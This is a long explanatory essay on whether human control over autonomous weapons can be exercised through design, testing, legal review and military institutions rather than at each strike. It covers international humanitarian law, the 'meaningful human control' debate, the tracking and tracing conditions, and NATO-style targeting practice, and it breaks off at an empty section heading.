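# Does locating human control in design and institutions weaken human control over autonomous weapons?

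## What human control over weapons means and where it can be exercised

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human action. It strikes when a sensor reading (heat, shape, speed, a radar emission) fits its *target profile*, the set of sensed features that it treats as marking a target. This doesn't require artificial intelligence. Landmines fit the definition, and so do the automatic guns that shoot down missiles closing on a ship. Apart from mines, armed forces have mostly limited such weapons to use against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and almost always with an operator who can step in. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, described this practice in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International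 Humanitarian Law* (2026) and warned that the limits are loosening as militaries bring AI into targeting and adopt loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Most accept that humans must keep control, but they disagree about what a human has to do, and when, to have it. Many states and some scholars hold that people can exercise control through how they specify, build, train and test a system (the *design-stage account*), or through doctrine, command, legal review and oversight (the *institutional account*). Both accounts treat control as *distributed* across decisions by several people at several stages. Critics reply that this lets a state remove people from the decision to use force while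 still claiming that humans are in control (the *dilution objection*). Judging this objection requires some knowledge of the law and of how an attack with such a weapon comes about.

### The duties of an attacker

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places three main duties on anyone who attacks. *Distinction* means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians or at soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Some objects, such as tanks, are military objectives by nature, but others, such as a requisitioned bus, are military objectives only while they serve the troops, so their status can change by the hour. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. No formula converts civilian harm into military advantage, so somebody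 has to judge whether the harm is excessive. *Precautions* require attackers to check that the target is military, choose the weapon and method that will do civilians the least harm, warn civilians where circumstances allow, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

These duties bind people. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets most of them out, addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, argued in a 2016 background paper that a machine that fires at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles is running a process, not applying the law, however well it performs. A commander has to have anticipated the results of that process when judging the attack lawful. States in the CCW's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, have provisionally agreed that humanitarian law puts its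 obligations on states, warring parties and individuals, "not on machines". This wording appears in the group's *Rolling text* (2025), a running draft of elements for a possible treaty.

This creates a problem for the user of an autonomous weapon, who does not know at activation which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC says users must satisfy themselves in advance that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. Nobody can do that for a weapon that roams a city for a week, so the ICRC concludes that compliance depends on tight limits on target types, area, duration and number of strikes. It adds that neither instructions issued beforehand nor a technical feature such as a self-deactivation mechanism is a sufficient precaution on its own. This reading carries weight but does not bind states, and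 the ICRC acknowledges that they disagree about what limits existing law implies.

### One attack, from specification to investigation

A loitering munition that hunts air-defence radars can serve as an example. The American rules are a convenient guide to its development and use because the US Department of Defense publishes them in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of a directive first issued in 2012.

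Human control begins with a weapon's specification. Military officials and engineers decide which radar emissions make up a munition's target profile, how long it can fly, and whether an operator can follow it and call it off. If nobody builds in a way to abort, no commander can abort later. For a March 2026 event listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Stockholm research institute SIPRI identified procurement as the phase in which buyers specify how human and machine will interact. In the United States, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development starts. The Pentagon exempts some, chiefly supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need, according to the Congressional Research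 Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

Testers then measure how the munition performs in practice, including how often it confuses, for example, an airport's radar with a missile battery's, and whether an enemy can fool it. The Pentagon wants evidence that a weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended, and will otherwise break off or request more input from the operator. Testers can send a bad system back, but they cannot test it in the exact place where it will later be used.

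Lawyers then carry out a *weapon review*, which checks whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to do this. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use. They must review it again if a modification changes how it selects or engages targets, and the ICRC counts changes that come from machine learning as modifications. American officials approve the weapon a second time before it is fielded.

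By then other officers are writing doctrine, training courses and rules of engagement. They decide who may authorise the munition's use, against which targets, and in what surroundings. For example, they might bar it from any area with a working civilian airport.

During planning, a commander and staff work with an actual enemy and an actual map. They decide whether to use this munition or another weapon that would let a person stop the strike, and they set the search area, the hours and the number of munitions. Planning is the earliest stage at which anyone can weigh the danger to the civilians who live there, rather than to civilians in general.

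Activation follows, and it may be the last step that involves a person. The ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation, reasoning that the law requires human assessments and a fully autonomous weapon leaves no later opportunity to make them. From then on, the commander's knowledge of the area becomes increasingly out of date.

Then the munition picks up an emission, matches it to the profile and dives. How much a person does at this stage varies between systems. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey with five levels:

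1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a supervisor can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks on the basis of the mission set at activation, with nobody involved afterwards.

The radar-hunting munition is at level 5, or at level 4 if the engineers gave it a data link. At levels 2 and 3, the software is a *decision-support system*, which proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve, and the weapon is not autonomous in the sense used here.

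If something has gone wrong, investigators can afterwards trace the fault, recommend punishment, and send doctrine or software back for revision. Article 36 expects them to start with the person who activated the weapon and work outwards to faulty technology or bad intelligence. In the rolling text, the expert group asks states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations.

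In this sequence, the designers and testers have the most power over what the weapon can do but know the least about the circumstances of any given strike, while the operator may know those circumstances well but be able to change very little. At level 5, nobody ever decides to hit *this* radar *now*. An *engagement decision* is a decision to apply force to a particular target, or in a particular attack, at a particular time and place. Whether pressing the launch button counts as one depends on how much a single "attack" can include. If it can include a whole day of hunting over a province, the commander has made an engagement decision. If each dive is a separate attack, it is much less clear that anyone has made one.

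Real systems are also more complex than a single munition with one profile. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes networks in which one sensor finds a candidate target, another component validates it and a third strikes, with the roles shifting as circumstances change. In such a network, it may be hard to say in advance what the weapon system is, let alone who controls it.

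### Meaningful human control and its rivals

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of a dispute with the British government. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But the Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that it would be only "a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without recourse to higher human authority. The ministry thought this would be entirely legal, provided that the controlling system appropriately assessed the principles of humanitarian law. In April, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) set the two statements side by side. A promise of human control meant little if it also allowed such an aircraft. The organisation observed that someone always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, "yet that alone is clearly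 not sufficient human control".

Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" to stop governments from counting mission-setting as enough, so the worry about diluting human control dates from the phrase's origin. The organization asked for meaningful human control *over individual attacks*. Under its proposal, the people responsible should have adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting any specific object as a target, and the likely effects. An operator should start the attack by a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack should answer for the outcome.

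The idea of meaningful human control spread quickly. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, counted at least nine states that raised human control at the CCW's expert meeting in 2014, and at least 27 a year later. Not all of them used the word "meaningful", and much of the phrase's appeal was that it committed them to so little. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, listed among its attractions that governments and publics could discuss it without technical knowledge, and noted that states had banned weapons causing "unnecessary suffering" without defining that term either. Article 36 acknowledged that "meaningful" marked a threshold for negotiators to define, and that "appropriate", "effective" or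 "sufficient" would have needed defining too. Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the phrase with "constructive ambiguity", but also call it little more than an empty box.

Early in the debate, speakers began to drop the words "over individual attacks" when they talked about human control. UNIDIR noted that they could then mean control over the weapon, over its critical functions, or over something else. By 2014 it was describing two camps. One held that control meant an operator who monitors the system and makes all the critical decisions, including the decision to attack a given target. The other thought that good design and reliable, predictable functioning could provide enough control without a person involved in each attack decision.

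The American formula is a few months older. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required designers to leave commanders and operators able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This differs from Article 36's wording in two ways. First, it requires judgement, which the Congressional Research Service stresses does not mean manual control of the weapon, only broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. Second, it applies to the use of force in general and does not mention individual attacks. A commander who sends the radar-hunter into a well-chosen area can therefore satisfy it without learning what the munition found. American officials explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained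 that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity when it revised the directive. The phrase may still become law, since the Senate Armed Services Committee put it into its draft of the annual defence bill in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The 2025 rolling text combines the two vocabularies in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The British government uses a similar phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", as UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* records. The expert group ties its phrase to compliance with international law. It wants such judgement and control both when forces use a weapon, through measures such as a responsible chain of command and limits on targets, area and duration, and "across the lifecycle", from research and design to review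 after use, so both camps can find their view in the text. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) noted that a later draft, from July 2026, had separate provisions on human control and on the life cycle. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that a conference in November gave the group two more years without deciding whether the result will be binding.

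### What the dilution objection claims

Nearly everyone in this dispute thinks the early stages matter. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition against these weapons, welcomed measures that help users understand their systems and called that understanding a key component of meaningful human control. Article 36 wants the technology to be predictable and reliable, and wants accountability to extend to those who build and maintain it. Defenders of the institutional account also consider the moment of use. The Pentagon requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

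Views differ on whether the work of engineers, testers, lawyers and planners, if done well, can replace a person's decision about a specific attack or only prepare for it. Human Rights Watch and IHRC want control over individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". The Netherlands has defended a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control while planning. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that this may work when planners already know what they will hit, but think it fails for targets that turn up later.

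The dilution objection bundles four claims that people often run together.

The central concern is that earlier decisions replace the decision to engage. A state points to a tested target profile and a planned search area, and treats the decision about the particular strike as already made. Article 36 puts this concern in legal terms. If autonomy lets the meaning of "an attack" expand from a tactical action to a whole operation, one human judgement covers more and more violence, and the rule that a human must judge each attack remains formally in place but has no practical effect.

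A separate claim is that responsibility is spread among so many people that nobody can be blamed. Amoroso and Tamburrini list the operator, the commander and the people who developed, manufactured and procured the weapon, and note that each could plead a limited role or the system's unpredictability. The expert group's draft states that responsibility cannot pass to machines, which is a sound principle but does not identify which person is responsible for a given strike.

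Critics also say that the person who remains has control in name only. Article 36 derived its standard from two premises, one of which is that someone who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not really in control. This premise applies equally to a decision-support system whose operator approves whatever appears on the screen.

The last claim is that outsiders cannot check whether a state has the control it claims. When Article 36 examined British policy in 2013, the government reviewed its new weapons for legality but did not publish the reviews, and it kept its rules of engagement confidential. If control lies in documents that only the state can read, outsiders have to take the state's word for it. One partial remedy is reporting to legislators. The US Congress now requires notice of any waiver under the Pentagon's directive and,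 until the end of 2029, a yearly report on approvals and deployments, though a report to defence committees may never reach the public.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A state could publish every review and still have taken the engagement decision away from people, or it could keep everything secret while its officers deliberate carefully over each strike. The claims also require different kinds of evidence. Experiments and battlefield records can show whether operators think before they approve a strike. But experiments cannot settle whether a decision made on Monday about a kind of target can count as a decision about the object that a munition finds on Thursday, because the answer depends on what law and morality require of the person who makes the decision.

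## Control through design and the tracking and tracing conditions

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the Delft University of Technology philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) made an influential argument that people can control a weapon without deciding on each strike. They objected that diplomats and engineers had adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" without a theory of what it meant, so nobody could derive rules or design guidelines from it. They proposed two conditions, neither of which mentions an operator. A system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts (*tracking*), and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own moral role (*tracing*).

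### Guidance control

The two conditions come from the literature on free will. In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked what makes people morally responsible for ordinary actions, given that every action may have causes that reach back beyond the person. They answered that people need *guidance control*, which depends on the mechanism, or process, that led the person to act.

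This mechanism has to be reasons-responsive. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) summarises the test as requiring that the mechanism lead the person to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and to act on some of those reasons in some circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees somebody hurt in the street and knows he ought to help, but cannot leave the house, fails the second part. The test uses imagined circumstances only as evidence about the mechanism that was actually at work, so the person doesn't need to have been able to bring them about.

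The mechanism also has to be the person's own. People make it their own when they see, on decent evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those effects. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but the reasons are somebody else's. By contrast, people who settle an important matter by tossing a coin have knowingly chosen a random procedure, so they remain responsible for the result.

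Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count a commander, an interface, software and a munition as one mechanism that leads to a strike, drawing on work in cognitive science that treats the mind as extending into tools. Fischer and Ravizza wrote their two requirements for control with a single person in mind. A weapon involves dozens of people, as well as machines that do some of the sorting and choosing, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rewrote both requirements.

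### Tracking

For the first condition they borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer switches off a Wimbledon final at match point, sure that Federer has won. In fact rain has stopped play and the BBC is showing last year's final, which Federer also won. Play resumes and he wins again. The viewer's belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. For Nozick, knowledge has to vary with the facts, as the mercury in a thermometer varies with the temperature. For a commander who uses a sensor system to find out whether there are children at a target, this gives two requirements:

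- If children were present, the system would report them.
- If no children were present, the system would not report any.

Both statements cover situations that may never arise, so a record without errors does not prove them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error. It relied on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

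Tracking requires a system to get the facts right and to vary its behaviour with people's reasons. If the figures at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander may have reason to change the plan, and the system must then act differently. Under this condition, a system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and hardware separate the person from the effect.

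To satisfy the tracking condition, the munition that hunts air-defence radars must respond both to the facts and to its commander's reasons. It has to dive on a missile battery's radar and leave an airport's radar alone. Its commander wants to protect aircrews but does not want to hit a battery that the enemy has parked beside a full hospital. If the target profile contains only the radar emission, the munition will dive on that battery anyway, and tracking fails. Engineers could add sensors, or the commander could confine the search to empty desert. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept both kinds of remedy. Their example is a driverless car that copes badly with cyclists, which planners can keep under control by giving the car a separate lane.

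They also cite a story from the Falklands War, in which a British Goalkeeper gun treated an incoming Exocet missile as friendly because allies used the same type. The story is doubtful, since the Royal Navy acquired the Goalkeeper only after that war. But it illustrates the fault they have in mind, where a system responds to a missile's type when its crew cares about who fired it.

### Tracing

Philosophers use "tracing" for cases in which responsibility goes back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car when it crashes, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to groups of people who work with machines. Airline pilots normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. A pilot who could have checked beforehand whether the system would allow the right action, and didn't,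 may be responsible for a later collision. If the pilot did check but an engineer or inspector had been careless, responsibility traces back to the engineer or inspector. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks feasible.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

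Because one person must pass both tests, tracing can fail even when everybody acts in good faith and the organisation has all the necessary knowledge. Suppose the munition's engineers know that it mistakes one model of airport radar for a battery's. They record this in a test report and assume that commanders will take care. The commander who launches the munition accepts full responsibility for it, but has never seen the report and overrates the weapon. Tracing fails because nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Tracing would succeed if the commander had read the report, understood it and moved the search area away from the airport.

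This is a lot to expect of commanders. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon. The list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that battlespace, whether the staff could deactivate it at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. The two philosophers doubt that commanders will manage all this just because a procedure requires it.

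### Absent operators and operators who press the button

The definition of tracking requires human reasons but does not specify whose. They can be those of designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers, with no limit on how long before a strike these people acted. A system can therefore be under control even if nobody is acting when it strikes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly say that control in the morally relevant sense does not require a person to be close to the effect in space or time. They add in a footnote that some defensive systems may be both fully autonomous and under meaningful human control. A plausible example would be a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles, far from any civilian aircraft, under a captain who knows its faults and is accountable for it.

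Under the same conditions, an operator can act and still lack control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on causes the strike, but may not know whether there are good reasons against it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this to acting under the influence of a phobia or a potent drug, when a person's mind causes the act but does not rationally control it. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* applies this point to the common military requirement that an operator be "in the kill chain". It finds the requirement too loose, because operators have incomplete information and little time, and tend to accept what a machine presents to them.

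Ranking weapons by how much the operator does is therefore not the same as ranking them by control. A weapon that waits for a person's approval can be less controlled than one that acts without it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* states the general principle that control depends mainly on how far a system's behaviour aligns with its controllers' reasons, and only secondarily on a causal link between them.

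### Nearer and more distant reasons

If many people's reasons can count, designers need some way to sort them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, worked one out for cars. A driver steers right to leave the motorway, but also to get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. The paper arranges such reasons on a scale. At the near end are simple intentions that immediately precede the behaviour, such as the intention to brake. Plans are further along, and at the far end are norms and values, which may belong to a company, a society or a state. All of these can be controllers. A reason's place on the scale depends on its order relative to the others, not on how many minutes pass before the vehicle responds. A vehicle on Mars that obeys a steering command 14 minutes late is still responding to a near reason.

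Mecacci and Santoni de Sio tested the scale on the 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot hit a lorry and killed its driver. The car responded well to nearer reasons, since it would have slowed if the driver had braked. It did not respond to his more distant intention to arrive safely. It failed to detect the lorry, and it had no way of recognising that he was unfit to take over and gradually stopping in response. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws the same distinction for software agents, which can follow each immediate instruction and still fail to serve their user's larger purposes. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more human intervention doesn't always bring more control, and that more automation sometimes does.

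They also offer a sample policy with two rules. The system ignores any reason that conflicts with a more distant one, and it follows the nearest reason that remains. In their example, a tired man tries to drive past a road accident. His car disables the pedals and pulls over, because the legal duty to help outranks his wish to get home. They do not insist on this ordering, and say that other policies could favour the driver.

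The ordering has mixed results when applied to weapons. The near reason might be an operator's wish to hit a particular radar. More distant reasons are the plan to open a corridor for aircraft and, beyond that, the law of war and the policy of the state. A weapon that followed the two rules would refuse an unlawful order, but if the plan called for a strike, it would also override an operator who wanted to spare a lawful target out of doubt or pity. The distant reasons in traffic are mostly rules that protect people, but in war they include the state's reasons for killing. Giving them priority makes a car safer, but in a weapon it could prevent a soldier from holding fire.

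### Whose reasons count

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) points out that the 2018 account required a system to track human reasons but did not specify whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this has to be settled case by case, by looking at the system, the chain of command and the circumstances. In their hardest case, a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They hold that the weapon satisfies both the tracking and tracing conditions, because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are wrong, and the commander is plainly culpable. But if the relevant reasons are those of the legislature that ratified the Geneva Conventions, the weapon fails the tracking condition.

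Veluwenkamp traces the trouble to an ambiguity in the word "reason". A *motivating* reason is whatever moves a person to act, such as a belief that it will rain and a wish to stay dry. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who carries an umbrella on a day that stays dry has a motivating reason but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons because guidance control does. Drug addicts have motivating reasons to take drugs, but they lack control because they cannot act on the good reasons they have to stop.

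On this reading, the unlawful commander's weapon would fail the tracking condition because it does not respond to facts that count against the attack. This departs from ordinary usage, in which a deliberate crime is a clear case of control. But it is closer to what diplomats want from the standard, since a test that an indiscriminate weapon can pass when used by a war criminal would be of little use in a treaty.

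Veluwenkamp's second argument concerns reasons that apply to everybody, which philosophers call *agent-neutral*. If the presence of civilians is a reason for anyone not to attack, the designer and the commander share it, and a weapon that responds to it does not thereby respond to one of them more than the other. Tracking then cannot identify who is responsible. Veluwenkamp sees three ways out:

1. Deny that moral reasons are agent-neutral, which means rejecting classical utilitarianism and many related theories.
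2. Return to motivating reasons, and give up the support of the theories of responsibility from which the account came.
3. Use tracking only to ask whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts, and let tracing alone determine who is responsible.

Veluwenkamp prefers the third option. It suits weapons well because the reason to spare civilians is highly impersonal. But it leaves only the tracing condition to identify a responsible person.

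Even if everyone agreed on whose reasons count, those reasons may not favour a single course of action once weighed. Kozlovski (2025) makes this point in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* and argues that it causes problems for both the tracking and tracing conditions. The problem is likely to arise in judgements of proportionality, since two conscientious commanders can weigh the same facts and reach different answers. Software that always resolves such cases the same way will follow the judgement of whoever set the threshold. It can't be said to have tracked *the* relevant reasons, because those reasons did not settle the matter.

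### Whether tracking is only reliability

Engineers might object that tracking is what they already call reliability, a device's ability to respond correctly across a range of conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven invite this objection by describing the factual side of tracking as an account of reliability and by letting designers set a threshold for probabilistic systems.

One of their footnotes contains a good reply. In it, a cockpit gauge always shows 10% more fuel than there is. The gauge tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the bias, but not for a new crew that hasn't been told. The device and its error are the same in both cases, so tracking must be a property of the people and the device together.

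The other difference concerns human reasons. Suppose the radar-hunting munition never misidentifies anything, but a ceasefire begins at noon and the munition dives at one o'clock. A data link or a shorter flight time would help, but better recognition would not. Without a link, the munition can respond only to the reasons its commander had at launch and to any changes its designers foresaw. The tracking condition therefore supports limits on how long such a weapon may search, much as the ICRC's reading of the law does, and it would be demanding for a state that relies on design alone.

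A related worry is that a machine which weighed reasons exactly as a good officer does could meet the tracking condition with no officer involved in any strike, so its control would resemble human control but no human would exercise it. The two philosophers can answer that the tracing condition would still be unmet, and that they never asked for machines with a general capacity for moral understanding, because people and surroundings can supply part of the response to reasons. Both answers are fair, but they again leave it to the tracing condition to require a human being.

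### Whether one person is enough

*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the theory to scientific research, takes it to mean that control exists as long as the two conditions hold for some of the people involved. Taken literally, this is easy to satisfy. An engineer who understood the munition thoroughly, accepted moral responsibility for it and left the manufacturer two years ago would meet the definition of tracing, despite knowing nothing about the province where the munition is flying and having no means of calling it back. The phrase "in the position to understand" makes the definition easier still to meet, since a person who could have understood the weapon but never did would also qualify.

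Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven evidently want more than that. They explain that tracing requires somebody involved to be able and willing to step in before harm is done, and not just a culprit who can be found afterwards. Kozlovski likewise says that it is not enough to name a safety driver or a software engineer arbitrarily as the responsible person. That person needs suitable training, and the system must make it feasible to act on the responsibility. The retired engineer fails these tests, but the tests appear only in explanations of the condition, so a government could quote its wording without them. Kozlovski also observes that the framework deliberately leaves "understanding" vague so that it can fit different settings. It might mean knowing how a system usually behaves or having expert knowledge of its internal logic, and for a weapon the difference between the two is large.

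It is also unclear what meeting both conditions would prove. The 2018 paper calls each of them necessary, which would mean that meeting both does not prove a weapon is under control. Yet the paper treats the unlawful commander's weapon as under control because it meets both, as if together they were sufficient. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio prefer to treat the conditions as criteria that a system can meet to different degrees. This is more practical for designers, and *Meaningful human control* (2021) is one of several works that turn the conditions into design requirements. But if control comes in degrees, somebody has to decide how much is enough for a weapon.

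### What the theory allows states to do

Whether a person must be present at the attack also depends on the purpose of control. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, distinguishes five purposes, which require people in different places. For safety, people belong wherever evidence shows that they reduce errors. For responsibility, there is more flexibility about where they are placed. Democratic engagement and consent involve the people whom the system affects. Dignity, on most accounts, requires a human to be the last step before someone is killed. The fifth purpose is to maintain trust in an institution, and the appearance of control may be enough for that.

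Tracking and tracing serve safety and responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention the objection that it is wrong in principle to let a machine decide over life and death, but they do not answer it with these conditions. They deny only that delegation as such destroys human responsibility. People who object on grounds of dignity can accept the whole theory and still demand that a person make the final decision.

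The two philosophers mostly sided with the critics about the weapons of their own time. They judged that robots could not follow the reasoning that the law requires, or tell ordinary civilians from civilians who appear to be taking part in armed resistance. A robot that could start an attack without supervision in an unstructured environment would therefore not be under meaningful human control. They also discussed Mark Roorda, who had argued that NATO's targeting procedures keep such weapons under control even with no operator at the moment of attack. They accepted the principle but not his conclusion, because existing procedures did not ensure that commanders understood the weapon or felt responsible for what it did. They left open the "conceptual possibility" that future weapons with a high level of autonomy could be under meaningful human control, if technology and institutions advanced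 and the weapons were used only in the right kind of operation.

A government that cites the theory to justify removing people from engagement decisions would have to leave most of this out. It would rely on the claim that control can work at a distance but ignore the requirement to show that such control exists for the particular weapon and environment. This misuse would not refute the theory, but the theory makes it too easy. The verdict on robots dates from 2018, and a state can say that its technology has improved since. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio concede that reasonable people and policy-makers may disagree about which reasons a system should track, and in practice the state that fields a weapon makes that choice. It could declare that its own rules of engagement contain the relevant reasons, name an officer who has passed the training course, and claim to meet both conditions without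 changing how it fights.

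## Control through doctrine, command and oversight

A trained officer's name and a set of rules are little evidence of human control by themselves. But armed forces also have working institutions, much older than target profiles, that decide where, when and against whom to use force. Defenders of the institutional account argue that an army controls a strike as an organisation, because many people each decide part of it, and that armies already control ordinary strikes this way. If so, requiring one person's decision at the moment of attack holds autonomous weapons to a stricter standard than a fighter pilot.

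### What the pilot decides

In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) and other work, the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof drew this argument from targeting practice. NATO forces plan attacks in a cycle. A commander sets objectives, and staff look for targets that would help achieve them and gather intelligence on each. Specialists work out which weapon would have the intended effect and estimate the harm to civilians. A commander then approves targets and assigns forces. A unit plans and carries out the mission, and analysts assess the result.

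In a planned strike on an arms depot with satellite-guided bombs, for example, analysts identify the building, lawyers advise on it, planners pick a bomb and fuse that will limit the blast, and a commander approves the attack, all before the pilot takes off. The pilot flies to the release point, checks the coordinates and drops the bombs. In cloud, the pilot may never see the depot. Even on a clear day, a roof looks much the same whether it covers shells or grain. The pilot can abort if something looks plainly wrong, such as a crowd in the yard, but cannot redo the analysts' work.

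Ekelhof concludes that human control lies with the military organisation, and that people who debate autonomous weapons should study how its members share it. If only control in the cockpit counted, air forces would have been bombing with little human control for decades. Pilots and operators often carry out decisions that others have made, so a rule that covered only the person who releases the weapon would regulate the wrong person.

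This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that control consists in the last click. It gives much less support to a state that wants to do without an engagement decision altogether, because somebody made one in the depot strike. A commander approved that specific building, whereas the commander who launches the radar-hunting munition has approved an area and a type of radar. The argument also works best for planned strikes. When targets turn up during a mission, aircrew and controllers have to do much more of the assessment themselves, since nobody could have done it earlier.

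### Why earlier control may be better control

Defenders of the institutional account can appeal to its consistency with existing practice. They can also argue that earlier decisions achieve things that a last-moment decision cannot.

Control set in advance may be the only feasible kind when nobody can supervise a system while it acts, according to *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, two scientists who work for the British defence ministry's laboratory but do not speak for the ministry. The paper lists several such conditions, including when an enemy jams the link, a missile is closing too fast, or there are more machines or more data than a person can follow. Planners can fix the area, the hours and the permitted behaviour beforehand, and can set criteria for aborting or disabling the weapon. A planner with legal advice and time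 to think may well judge better than a tired operator with only seconds to decide.

Institutions also bring in considerations that an operator can't supply. In an older paper on its targeting practice, Australia described rules of engagement as directions on when its forces may use force "in furtherance of government policy", which includes political and diplomatic considerations. A cabinet can forbid a lawful strike near a border because it might bring a neighbour into the war, a risk the operator may not know about.

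Adding more checks does little if they all rely on the same data. Suppose three offices check a target profile, and each misses one serious fault in ten. If their errors are independent, a fault gets past all three only once in a thousand times. But offices in one organisation tend to share information, so they can miss the same fault. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners had meant to strike a Yugoslav military supply office but had worked out its location wrongly. Several reviews should have caught the mistake, but George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the databases the reviewers relied on still placed the embassy at its old address. The bomber's crew had no way to know about the mistake, which supports Ekelhof's point about where control lies.

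Organisations can also correct a fault for every later strike. If a munition confuses two radars, an operator who notices may save one airport from attack, but an investigator's report can lead engineers to change the target profile across the whole stock.

Australia has also argued from self-interest, telling other CCW members that "uncontrolled or unpredictable systems have no military utility". That is probably true of weapons that might attack their own side. The argument is less reassuring about civilians, because a weapon can do what its commander wants and still kill too many of them.

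A three-part series in the journal *International Law Studies* (2025) turns considerations like these into an account of who decides what. Its author summarises it in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*. The series treats control as a chain of judgements by developers, commanders and operators:

- **Developers** choose the learning technique, compile and clean the training data, and design the operator's display. Unrepresentative data can make a weapon misidentify targets systematically. If lawyers join late, engineers will already have settled questions of law through technical choices.
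- **Commanders** decide whether to deploy the weapon and set its area, hours and categories of target. They don't need to write code, any more than they need to know the physics of bullets, but they do need to know how the weapon is likely to fail. No testing regime can predict everything, so they have to judge how much uncertainty a mission can bear.
- **Operators** guide the weapon, observe it and terminate its engagements. In some ways they have the least control of anyone in the chain, and a display that hides uncertainty can make their intervention merely symbolic.

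The constraints that commanders set can therefore matter more than a last-minute intervention. The series still describes the operator as "the final—but not the only—safeguard of human judgment". It also warns against assuming control that may not exist in practice, and calls on states to specify where, when and by whom judgement is exercised. That last recommendation is the most useful because it replaces a general assurance with a list that others can check for gaps.

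### The British and Australian models

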